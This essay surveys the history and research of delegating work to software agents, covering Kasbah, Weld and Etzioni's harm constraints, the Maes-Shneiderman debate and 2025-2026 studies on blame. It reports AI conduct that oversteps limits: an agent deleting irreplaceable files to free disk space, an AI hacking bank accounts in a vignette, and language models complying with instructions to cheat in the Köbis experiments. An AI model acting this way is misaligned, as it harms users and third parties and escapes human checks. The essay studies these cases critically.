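Lieberman advised designers to "suggest rather than act". He wrote that many people feared, with some reason, that an agent would make a bad decision without their consent. A suggestion only had to be better than nothing. Letizia could also make a quick guess and improve on it later, because the agent would get another chance as the user kept browsing. The user wasted only a glance on a bad recommendation for a web page, so Letizia did not need to be very accurate or to ask the user to accept or reject anything.

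This worked for browsing because no single page mattered much and the user was present. It would not help a manager who wants an agent to answer the supplier during a flight. Suggestions also take attention, and Lieberman acknowledged that some users might find the changing windows distracting or feel obliged to watch them. He based these principles on building and using Letizia and did not report a controlled test of whether it helped people find better pages.

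Mitchell's group built a similar guide, WebWatcher, and reported that it had given over 5,000 tours to people browsing Carnegie Mellon's website (Joachims, Freitag and Mitchell, 1997). WebWatcher marked a recommended link with a pair of eyes on the page itself, and the user chose whether to follow it.

### Kasbah and bargaining within limits

Maes and her student Anthony Chavez gave agents much more authority in Kasbah, an online marketplace. *Kasbah* described how a seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it until it reached the minimum at the deadline. The owner chose whether the price fell steadily or stayed high until late. Buying agents did the reverse. Owners could also require their approval before an agent closed a deal.

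Agents in the 1996 prototype traded playing cards. In one example, a selling agent asked 100 for the ace of spades and would go down to 50, while a buying agent offered 70 and would go up to 110. After 75 seconds the buying agent offered 81, but the selling agent was asking 83 and refused. Nineteen seconds later the selling agent offered the card to the same buying agent for 79, and the buying agent accepted.

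The seller's agent followed every instruction but still got two less than it could have. People who tried the prototype complained about this. They knew how the agents worked, but were disappointed when an agent took the first acceptable offer although a better one was available. They wanted to give broad directions, as they would to an estate agent, and leave the tactics to the software.

For the next trial, the researchers changed the bargaining so that an agent first asked what the other side would pay, and took that price if it was higher than its own. But they simplified the agents in other ways. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues explained in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that early tests had suggested people were uncomfortable delegating a purchase or sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. They concluded that users' trust, more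 than the technology, limited how sophisticated such agents could be. Satisfying both groups of testers is hard because an agent that weighs everything a good negotiator would is also harder to predict.

The trial took place at a Media Lab symposium on 30 October 1996. Each of the 171 participants received three objects and 50 units of play money, and could create agents at twenty computer kiosks. When two agents agreed on a price, the deal was binding, and their owners learned of it by pager. An agent that seemed unlikely to make a deal could also page its owner to suggest a better offer. Agents could make deals within their owners' price limits, but could only recommend changing those limits.

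In six hours, participants and organisers created 625 agents, and 510 of these made deals, or about 255 trades, since each trade needed two agents. The organisers added some of the agents near the end to distribute leftover goods, so the success rate partly reflects their help. Participants stayed closely involved, changing or deleting agents 6.5 times on average. When someone spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch, people rushed to change what their agents would pay, and the price of watches fell sharply until the organisers corrected the rumour.

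Some people's agents bought more than their owners could afford. Each agent had its own price limit, but no information about how much money its owner had or what the owner's other agents were buying. An owner with 50 units could create three agents with limits of 40 each, and all three could buy something without breaking a rule. Chavez and colleagues found other causes, including that some participants assumed they could get credit or did not worry because the money was not real. They considered linking agents so that a purchase by one would stop the others, but thought teaching participants to use this would take too long.

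Because the trial used play money, it is hard to know how people would behave with their own money. The organisers also used spare goods and cash to complete trades when one party did not turn up, so the trial could not show what would happen when an owner refused to honour an agent's deal. The group expected this problem in a longer trial and planned to let users report untrustworthy traders. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) described the later marketplace, where agents still negotiated and closed deals for their owners.

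### Scheduling visitors at Bell Labs

An agent may have to deal with many people besides the one who gave it the task. *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* (Kautz, Selman and colleagues, 1994) describes a "visitorbot" built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to arrange meetings for visiting researchers. The host of a visit normally had to announce it, collect everyone's preferred times, draw up a schedule that included the lab director, and often change it at the last minute.

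In the first version, the visitorbot emailed a form to everyone. Small typing errors often made the replies unreadable to the program, and a person had to step in. Everyone except the host objected to using it, because it saved the host's time by taking up theirs. How much an agent helps the person it serves is therefore a poor measure of whether it should ask more questions, since other people may have to answer them.

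Kautz and colleagues then gave each person a "userbot", a personal agent that handled messages from the visitorbot. The userbot opened a window where the person could click on preferred times, and people liked this better than arranging visits without software. People decided whom they wanted to meet and when they were free, and the visitorbot used a standard mathematical method to build a schedule that satisfied as many of these preferences as possible.

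Kautz and colleagues wanted users to remain in "ultimate control". Some users found the windows disruptive, so the next version normally held its questions, except urgent ones, until the user was ready. Users also generally objected to letting any program delete their incoming mail. The researchers avoided this problem by giving each userbot a separate mail address, so that it could handle messages from other agents without touching the user's own mail. They also proposed that a userbot could decide by itself whether to give out a home telephone number, following a rule chosen by the user that allowed it for people in the user's address book but not for strangers.

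### Building limits on harm into the planner

Etzioni and Weld gave their Internet Softbot broad goals, and it worked out the steps. If a user asked for all of a researcher's technical reports not already stored locally, the program found the researcher's computer, checked which reports were available, compared them with the local files and fetched the missing ones. Because users specified only the result, they might not foresee how the program would get it.

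Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described an agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. This is Wiener's problem of a badly stated purpose, because the user wanted more space but did not say to keep the files. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, which takes priority over obeying orders.

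Weld and Etzioni turned part of this idea into two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from making a given condition false. One such condition is that a file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If this is true of a file before the agent starts, it must remain true after every step of the plan, but the agent need not repair violations that already existed. A "restore" constraint allows a temporary change but requires the agent to undo it by the end, for example by compressing a file again after reading it.

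A dont-disturb constraint always overrode the user's request, and the request always overrode a restore constraint. An agent would not free disk space if it could do so only by destroying files, but it would leave a file uncompressed if the task required it.

The planner checked each action before adding it to a plan. If deleting a paper would break the rule about files, it had four possible responses:

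- Disavow the problem, if the harmful condition already existed. This would not apply here, because the paper was still on the disk.
- Confront it, if the action caused harm only under certain conditions, by making sure those conditions did not hold. This would not work either, because deleting a file always removes it.
- Evade it, by adding a step that kept the rule satisfied. The agent could copy the paper to tape and then delete it.
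- Refuse to use the action, and look for another way to free the space.

A confidence threshold would not give the same protection. An agent that had often seen its user delete old drafts might be 95 per cent confident about deleting another, even if this one had no copy. The dont-disturb rule would prevent the deletion at any level of confidence, without asking the user for approval. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a rule about files would not prevent an embarrassing email.

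The method also assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changed while it worked, and that every action had a predictable effect. If the agent wrongly believed that a tape contained a good copy, it could obey the rule and still destroy the only version. Weld and Etzioni listed relaxing these assumptions as an unsolved problem. They presented the paper as a call for more research and did not claim to have found the right way to define harm.

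Weld and Etzioni also considered the second half of Asimov's rule, which would require an agent to stop people from harming themselves. Computers already did this in a small way by making users confirm that they wanted to delete all their files. A more vigilant agent might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect useful jobs to watch for danger, and they expected users to find it extremely annoying.

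## An agent's mistakes compared with a human assistant's

Weld and Etzioni wanted to build agents that could not do certain kinds of harm. Pattie Maes assumed that agents would keep making mistakes and asked which ones a user could tolerate. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Scott Berkun, a usability specialist at Microsoft, she compared the agent with a human helper, who also makes mistakes. Elon University keeps her answer in its archive of early predictions about the internet.

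### Maes's argument from delegation

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Agents will never be completely accurate.
2. Anyone who delegates a task, to a person or to a program, gives up some accuracy, because the delegate won't do it quite as the principal wanted.
3. People have more work than time, so they have to delegate some of it.
4. A mistake costs little in many tasks and a great deal in others.
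5. The principal should therefore match an agent's autonomy to the cost of a mistake, and keep the tasks where that cost is high.

Maes gave the example of a program that suggested articles from newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. She had never had time to read the newsgroups, so even when the program suggested a dull article or missed a good one, it did more than she could have done without it.

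The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Secretaries also make mistakes, so someone who refuses to use an agent merely because it makes them would, to be consistent, have to refuse to employ a secretary. The case for delegating depends on how many extra mistakes the principal accepts and how serious they are. Suppose a manager misjudges one message in a hundred and an agent misjudges three. Delegating a hundred messages then adds two mistakes. If each costs £5 to put right, the manager pays £10 to avoid handling a hundred messages, but if each costs £5,000, the manager pays £10,000.

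Maes's advice to keep tasks where mistakes would be serious is too strict when the delegate is better at them than the principal. People hand their tax returns and lawsuits to others because mistakes would be expensive and they would make more of them alone. Part of the trouble is that "accuracy" can mean doing a task the way the principal would or getting it right. Managers know best whom they want to see, so delegating that choice can only reduce accuracy. But MYCIN chose antibiotics about as well as Stanford's specialists, so a less experienced doctor might have been more accurate by following it.

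Maes took the comparison further in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a printed debate with Ben Shneiderman. She said a software agent acts on what it knows of a user's preferences, as a travel agent does when buying a ticket. She also compared software agents to car mechanics. She would not want to repair her car's engine herself, even with a perfect interface for doing so. She did not know exactly how the mechanic would do the job, but was content to give up control over the details if the result was more or less satisfactory and saved her time.

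Drivers let mechanics repair their brakes even though a bad repair can kill. They do so because the mechanic is more skilled, and because they can judge a garage by its reputation and complain to it afterwards. The example therefore fits poorly with the advice that people should keep tasks where a mistake could do serious harm. It supports a looser rule, that a principal may delegate even a dangerous task to someone competent and accountable.

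In a later interview with Edge, an online science magazine, Maes said she chose the word "agent" partly to warn people that something else was acting for them and might not do the job as they would have. She also backed away from part of the newsreader example, because an agent that picks a person's news will sometimes leave out things the person would have wanted, and its selection can narrow over time to one kind of story. Her group therefore built a version that highlighted articles in the full newspaper and left the rest in view. Readers soon notice a dull recommendation but can't notice a good article that never appears, so they can't reliably judge how many mistakes an agent makes from the ones they see.

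### Delegation as an accepted risk

Leonard Foner, another researcher at the Media Lab, had already linked delegation with risk in *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993). He observed that delegating means handing control to something with different memories and experiences, and possibly different aims. The user has to balance the risk that the agent will do something wrong against trust that it will do it right, which depends on how predictable the agent is to the user and how serious a mistake would be. Maes's short statement covers the seriousness of a mistake, while Foner adds that the user needs an accurate picture of the agent. Someone who wrongly thinks an agent understands sarcasm may trust it with jokes it will take literally.

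Foner's main example was Julia, a program by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon that joined text-based virtual worlds as if it were another player. Julia gave directions, carried messages and repeated gossip. It could fail in three ways:

- It might not notice that someone had spoken to it, which did little more than make it seem rude.
- It might misunderstand a remark and give an absurd reply, which the player would usually recognise as absurd.
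- It might understand the question and give a wrong answer, which a player could believe and act on.

The main risk was a wrong answer, and even that risk was small, because a lost player in a game can ask someone else. Foner had never seen Julia give wrong directions, though some were slightly out of date. He thought people could safely trust agents in games and social life, but might hesitate to let one run the control rods of a nuclear reactor. He also wanted agents to degrade gracefully, meaning that when they misunderstood part of a task they should still complete most of it.

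Foner thought less of travel agents than Maes did. He had no regular travel agent, so he booked each trip through a stranger who didn't know when he liked to fly or on which airline. He considered such a person little more than a friendlier front end to the reservation system. Maes's comparison fits a human assistant who remembers the client.

Milewski and Lewis (1997), in *Delegating to Software Agents*, drew on management research about how people delegate. A manager who delegates has to explain the work, decide whom to trust and check the result, so some managers keep work that a subordinate could do. Milewski and Lewis wanted designers of agents to consider the same problems, so that an agent would be easy to instruct and its work easy to follow. Even an accurate agent may not be worth using if the user spends longer explaining a meeting than arranging it would take.

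### Where the comparison breaks down

Shneiderman rejected the comparison altogether, arguing in the debate with Maes that interactions between people are a poor model for an interface. Other critics identified specific ways the comparison fails.

Erickson pointed out that people have little experience of things that are clever in one narrow domain and utterly stupid in another. When a program does one thing well, they expect it to do other things well too. That expectation is fairly reliable with human assistants. A secretary who handles a difficult client tactfully will probably also see that a funeral matters more than a sales call. But an agent that has scheduled two hundred sales calls perfectly may never have had to deal with a funeral, and users can't infer much from its record about how it would handle one. A user who has come to trust the agent on easy cases may therefore be wrong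 to trust it on the first hard one.

Users also cannot easily undo something they did not start. Erickson described a Saturday evening in an Apple building whose energy system switched off the lights when it expected the building to be empty. A six-year-old girl asked her father to make the computer do it again, and he could not. In ordinary software, the user gives a command, sees the mistake and reverses it. When a program acts by itself, the user may notice only much later and may not know which action caused the trouble. The program may also describe its action in terms the user would not use, so someone trying to control the fourth-floor lights may not recognise an entry about a power subsystem.

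A human secretary also acts without being told to, but the manager can ask what happened and tell the secretary to fix any mistake. Language-model agents have narrowed this difference, because users can now question them in ordinary language. The agent's answer may still be wrong, and some consequences cannot be undone.

A deeper objection, which Brown and Duguid raised in *The Social Life of Information*, is that nobody can give orders that cover every possibility, except in the simplest tasks. Human delegation works because the person following the orders uses judgement, and sometimes shows "sympathetic disobedience" when circumstances change. In their example of online share trading, a program executes an order as written even when there are too few buyers and sellers for a sensible price, while a good broker would have held it back. Labour unions have long exploited this reliance on judgement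 by having employees follow their contracts to the letter, which makes the work impossible.

Brown and Duguid held that people learn this judgement by living and working with others, and that software does not have it. This was a fair description of the agents of their time, which mostly followed rules or matched patterns. It is too sweeping for language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about human experience and can often infer what an instruction leaves out. But an agent still needs discretion, and its principal has to find out whether it has enough for a particular task.

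The goals themselves may also shift. Brown and Duguid cited the anthropologist Jean Lave, whose group followed shoppers round a supermarket. The shoppers set out with lists and afterwards described their purchases in terms of best buys and lowest prices, but they kept changing what they wanted as they shopped. An agent with the same list would have bought exactly what was on it, and the shopper might still have been disappointed.

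### One mistake in many copies

Maes compared one agent with one assistant. But thousands of people may use copies of the same agent, and the copies can all make the same mistake.

Suppose a court sends an oddly worded notice of a hearing to 1,000 managers, and each has a human secretary with a 2 per cent chance of misreading it. If the secretaries err independently, about 20 will misread it, and the number will almost never pass 40. Now suppose the managers all use the same agent, which also has a 2 per cent chance of misreading such a notice. Most of the time nobody is affected, but when the agent misreads a notice, all 1,000 managers miss the hearing.

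Each manager runs the same risk in both cases, so the difference matters little to a manager choosing an assistant, but it matters a great deal to the court. An advantage of shared mistakes is that the developer can correct every copy at once, while 20 secretaries would each have to learn separately.

Each learning agent at the Media Lab copied its own user, so the agents would have differed from one another. But Maes's group found that they were slowly learning the same lessons, for example that messages from mailing lists matter less than personal ones. In the *Wired* interview that Elon University preserves, Maes explained that agents could learn faster by starting from shared libraries of experience. Those agents would then also pick up any wrong lessons in the library.

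### Who can be blamed or dismissed

A secretary has a reason to be careful because a manager can dismiss a careless one. The manager can also delete a careless agent, but the prospect of deletion gives an ordinary program no reason to take more care. Crowston and Malone saw an advantage in delegates without interests of their own, because they would not shirk, but such delegates also have no job or reputation to protect.

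When an agent makes a mistake, someone else has to answer for it. Elon University records that Maes told *Wired* people would question who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want. Brown and Duguid thought the owner was the obvious candidate but often could not see what the agent had done or why. They feared that agents would act autonomously without being accountable, leaving owners to answer for actions they could not control. The problem gets worse when programs from different makers interact, because each company's help line may blame the other company.

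### The reply that controls matter more

The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis has defended a version of Maes's position for the agents of 2026. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) argued that whether delegating to an AI agent is wise or reckless depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable. A manager who delegates a task remains accountable for it.

He supported this with failures that involved no AI. Barings, a 230-year-old bank, collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid enormous losses. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, and nobody was clearly in charge of supervising him. The inquiry found that managers had not understood the work, separated the duties or acted on warnings, but it did not blame delegation itself. Boeing contracted out so much of its 787 airliner that it lost sight of problems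 at its suppliers, and the aircraft was almost three years late.

These cases show that a human delegate without controls can do as much damage as any program, but Spinellis conceded that the same controls do not work equally well on both. An agent can make thousands of changes before a person finishes one, so a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors. People have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in one another, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent is also less likely than a conscientious employee to object that a correct instruction makes no sense.

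If Barings had separated duties, a second person in charge of the records would have had little reason to hide Leeson's losses. But if a company has one copy of a model check another's work, both may misread the same document in the same way. The company needs a check that fails in different ways from the model, such as review by a person, an automatic test or a fixed spending limit.

Spinellis's safeguards include tests, restricted access, points of review, records of every action, spending limits and easy reversal. He would delegate tasks that are bounded, visible, reversible and objectively checkable. He would not delegate final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, judgements about employment or the law, or irreversible payments. This is close to Maes's rule, but it depends on whether anyone would detect a mistake as well as how serious the mistake would be.

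Maes and Spinellis differ over lost skills. Maes was happy never to learn about cars as long as she could call a mechanic. Spinellis warned that a professional who delegates all analysis may lose the ability to judge it. A driver can tell whether the car starts without knowing how the engine works, but an accountant who can no longer follow the accounts may not be able to tell whether an agent's figures are right.

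A supplier can change the model behind an agent without notice, as Spinellis observed. A user who trusts the agent because of its record may then be relying on the record of a different program. This is a difficulty for the approach Maes expected, in which users give an agent more freedom as it earns their trust and set their confidence thresholds accordingly.

### How people react when a program errs

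Experiments suggest that people often react differently to the same mistake depending on whether a person or a program made it.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked briefly at pictures of terrain and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They had help from an aid that the researchers described as either a machine or another person. Students rated the machine more favourably in questionnaires, but they were more likely to neglect useful help from it than from the person, and they generally preferred to rely on themselves. To explain the contrast, the researchers suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out and damage trust more.

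Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the reaction its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their five experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would later do, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person or made forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or the human forecaster's.

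The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. Many also thought a person would be better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, while the model would be more consistent. If that belief explains the loss of confidence, an agent that visibly learns from corrections might keep more trust than a fixed model, although these experiments did not test such an agent.

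Erickson had seen something similar among users of DowQuest, a commercial news service that accepted questions in plain English. New users thought it was intelligent, but its first list of articles usually included some obviously irrelevant ones. A few people decided it was no good and never returned, so they missed its most useful feature, which let users pick the good articles and ask for more like them. Erickson did not think these people foolish, since anyone should reject a spreadsheet that adds incorrectly, but DowQuest worked more like a new assistant than a spreadsheet.

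Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, participants estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), participants moved an average of 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from people. The same preference appeared when participants forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. It weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

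The two findings can be reconciled. Logg and colleagues' participants took advice without first seeing the algorithm fail, while the aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments appeared after people had watched the model err. People seem to trust a program readily at first and lose that trust quickly once they see it make mistakes. This makes their trust a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent should have, because a new user may give an untested agent too much freedom and then abandon a good one after its first visible mistake. The pattern also gives some support to Maes's advice to begin with suggestions, since a bad suggestion does less harm than a bad action. But users then see the agent's early mistakes, and some may stop using it before it improves.

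### Delegates told to cheat

A delegate can also do wrong by following an instruction exactly. In 1993 a newspaper columnist worried that a calendar agent might invent an appointment to get its user out of a meeting. Foner could not see why this was a new kind of deception, since people already used answering machines to screen their calls. But delegates differ in whether they will lie on request, and researchers have since measured this.

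Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran thirteen experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants reported the result of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

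- They wrote explicit rules saying what to report for each roll. About three quarters remained honest.
- They chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from. Cheating increased.
- They set a dial between accuracy and profit, and left the method to the machine. Only 12 to 16 per cent asked for complete honesty.

Unlike people who wrote rules, those who turned the dial towards profit did not have to spell out the lie. An earlier version of the work, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reported that the pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to. Designers usually regard broad goals as convenient because the user need not plan each step. These results suggest that broad goals also make it easier to ask for something one would be ashamed to do or put in writing.

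The researchers then let participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human delegate or a language model. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines complied more often when told to be completely dishonest. In the die task, about 93 per cent of the machine delegates complied, compared with about 42 per cent of the human ones. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were about 61 and 26 per cent.

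This is some of the best evidence for Brown and Duguid's point about disobedience. Many human delegates refused an instruction to cheat someone else, and a principal who uses a machine loses that safeguard, or escapes it. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings to the models reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and that the most effective warnings explicitly prohibited the particular form of cheating. Like Weld and Etzioni's rule against destroying files, such a prohibition requires someone to foresee the harm. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for later ones. The stakes were also small, and people might cheat less, or more, on a real tax return.

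### Whom people blame

A user who gives an agent a broad goal may also escape some of the blame for what it does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a fictional theft to about 160 British and American participants. In every version an AI hacked into bank accounts, but the researchers varied who had chosen to do it. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

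| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose to hack accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Participants blamed the user less and the AI more once the AI chose the method. Their judgments hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal, even though the user hadn't asked for anything like that goal. They still gave the user almost 50 points of blame in that case, perhaps because the user had started the system.

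Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants judged that the person played a larger causal role than an AI that did the same thing. By this measure, people hold a human assistant more responsible than a software agent for the same act. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants gave the developer a large causal role and the user a smaller one than before, but they did not reduce the AI's role.

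Earlier research is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, a healthcare study that found little difference, and an agricultural study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. Their own story was about a crime, and people may judge an honest mistake, such as a missed school play, quite differently.

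An AI system cannot pay for the damage it causes, so it matters where its share of the blame goes. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one. In a case where an AI system destroyed business data, one participant assigned it 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone first.

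People who thought of their everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI. The correlation was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Three participants had started with the same percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript, and went in different directions:

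| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The third | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who raised the company's share to 55 per cent held the company responsible for its AI, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. The one who gave the company 47 per cent divided the AI's 15 points in proportion to the existing shares, of which the company had 40 out of the remaining 85. The participant who reduced the company's share to 30 per cent shifted blame from the company to the victim and the user.

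In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants initially blamed the AI in 97 case judgements. In 71 of these (73 per cent), some of that blame ended up with the victim, the user or both, instead of all going to the company. Much of this was proportional sharing, but the victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 26 of the 95 judgements (27 per cent) for which the researchers could calculate one. The participants decided alone and online, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. If real jurors behave similarly, a person harmed by an agent's mistake could receive less compensation because jurors had assigned them some of the agent's blame.

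## The dispute over user control and responsibility, 1995 to 1998

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a large conference in Atlanta on how people use computers. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland and had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. He wanted users to stay in control of what their software did, while Maes thought they would have to delegate more and more tasks to it. They were arguing largely about software that did not exist yet. *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), the Atlanta conference's press release, admitted that successful agents were "very rare".

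### Controls that users can see and reverse

In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, his paper for the January conference, Shneiderman wanted direct manipulation interfaces to have visible objects and immediate results. He also wanted users to point or press labelled buttons instead of typing complicated commands, and each action to be small, quick and reversible. Users who can see what an action did and undo it can fairly be held responsible for it.

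Shneiderman showed the audience FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. A similar display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken far longer. The researchers noticed some odd lines of dots and suspected a bug, but the dots represented young people brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing drugs. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

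The example is a good argument for showing people their data, but they need time to look at it. For repetitive work, Shneiderman proposed letting users specify the automation themselves, as drivers do when they tune a car radio and hold down a button to store the station. He was less keen on programs that guessed, such as Eager, which monitored users' actions for repetition. When it detected two similar sequences, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to do the rest. A test with seven people went well on two specific tasks, but Shneiderman wrote that the approach had proved difficult to generalise.

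He also had doubts about approval steps. He thought that asking users before changing something was helpful, but that the interruption could annoy them and break their concentration. He preferred control panels, where users set the rules in advance. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) applies that idea to language models.

### Overload and the control of details

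Maes replied that computing had outgrown this style. Twenty years earlier, one person typically used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. The web changed constantly without its users doing anything. So many people had built it, with so little common structure, that she thought nobody could display it visually as Shneiderman had displayed films. Its new users could not program a video recorder. They also had more to keep track of each year, and Maes argued that anyone with too much work eventually has to delegate.

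In 1995 she had gone further, telling *Wired* that agents were "the only solution" to the complexity of online information and that better interfaces would not be enough. Elon University preserves the remark.

Shneiderman's supporters feared that delegation meant losing control. Maes answered by comparing an agent to a car mechanic. She gave up control over the details of a repair, but still chose what to have repaired. She added that users should be able to hand over a task without feeling out of control, and that they needed to understand what an agent did and what its limits were.

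Her distinction works when the user cares only about the result. It is less convincing when a detail affects the result, as people who tried Kasbah found when their agents took the first acceptable offer and lost them money. Users may not know which details matter to them until an agent gets one wrong. A manager, for example, may not care how an agent words a refusal to a supplier until it mentions a hospital appointment.

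### Who answers for a failure

Shneiderman said at the start of the January debate that responsibility would be its central issue. In his paper, he complained that advocates of agents usually avoided the subject and that their designs rarely let users monitor an agent's performance. He also objected to the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they encouraged people to hold the computer responsible, as newspaper articles he had collected did. In his view, either programmers or operators caused computer failures, and people should say so.

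Maes agreed that users should take responsibility for their agents, since they had given the software its task and it ran on their behalf. She did not see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software.

This seems to conflict with what she had written for the Atlanta conference. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she looked forward to a cooperative process in which people would no longer take responsibility "for every move the computer makes". The two statements are compatible if users answer for the outcome without approving each step, as employers often do for their staff.

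But an agent that learns raises a problem that a word processor doesn't. If a manager declines five sales calls, the agent might learn from them and decline a meeting with an important supplier. The manager didn't choose to refuse the supplier, and no rule written by the developer mentioned suppliers. Both contributed to the mistake, though neither could easily have predicted it. Shneiderman was right that only people can answer for it, but this does not settle how to divide the responsibility between the manager and the developer.

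Maes had suggested that the autofocus cameras Shneiderman used were agents of a sort. While the two were speaking in Atlanta, Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Shneiderman's camera, and Shneiderman later found almost all of the slides unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the picture. Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background.

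In a note printed beside the debate, Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, Wexelblat and the manufacturer, and assigned none to the camera itself. He accepted some because he owned the camera and had not explained it. He wrote that Wexelblat might share the blame as the user, and that the manufacturer might share it for a design that gave too little feedback.

The photographs support Shneiderman's view that people need some knowledge to use an agent well. They also show that predictable behaviour is not enough, because the camera worked as it always did. Wexelblat needed the camera to show him what it had focused on before he pressed the button, while he could still move it.

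### Cockpits and medicine

In January, an audience member observed that studies had repeatedly shown that users often make mistakes, and asked how the two positions applied to decisions made under time pressure, in medicine or in a cockpit.

Maes said she had been working on a completely different kind of task. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, "it is not a big deal". She expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right, and had chosen tasks where they did not need to be.

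Shneiderman answered by pointing to research on nuclear control rooms and aircraft, in which Sheridan was a leading figure. He said that operators tend to switch off an automatic system if they cannot predict what it will do, and that they may do so in an emergency, just when it could help. He wanted designers to keep such systems simple and test them thoroughly, and operators to train for every emergency, because people under such pressure can do only what they have rehearsed.

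A case in *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), a report on a workshop about users' control of computers, partly supports him. A group had built a program to teach US Navy students how to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps worked, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well. The Navy insisted on teaching a single procedure. It had good reasons, since crews change often and people under stress are more likely to complete a fixed sequence. But when something breaks, a student who knows only the standard procedure may be stuck.

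Neither speaker really answered the question, which was about mistakes by people. Both replied mainly about the machine. Shneiderman discussed operators who trusted automation too little, but not those who trust it too much and might make a mistake by following a predictable system.

### What each side conceded

Their positions moved closer as they argued. Maes now said that agents complemented direct manipulation and could not replace it, a clear retreat from her earlier claim of "the only solution". She argued that an agent could never predict every film she might want to see, so she would still need a good way to search for films herself. Users also had to be able to bypass the agent. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, with no cartoon face on the screen.

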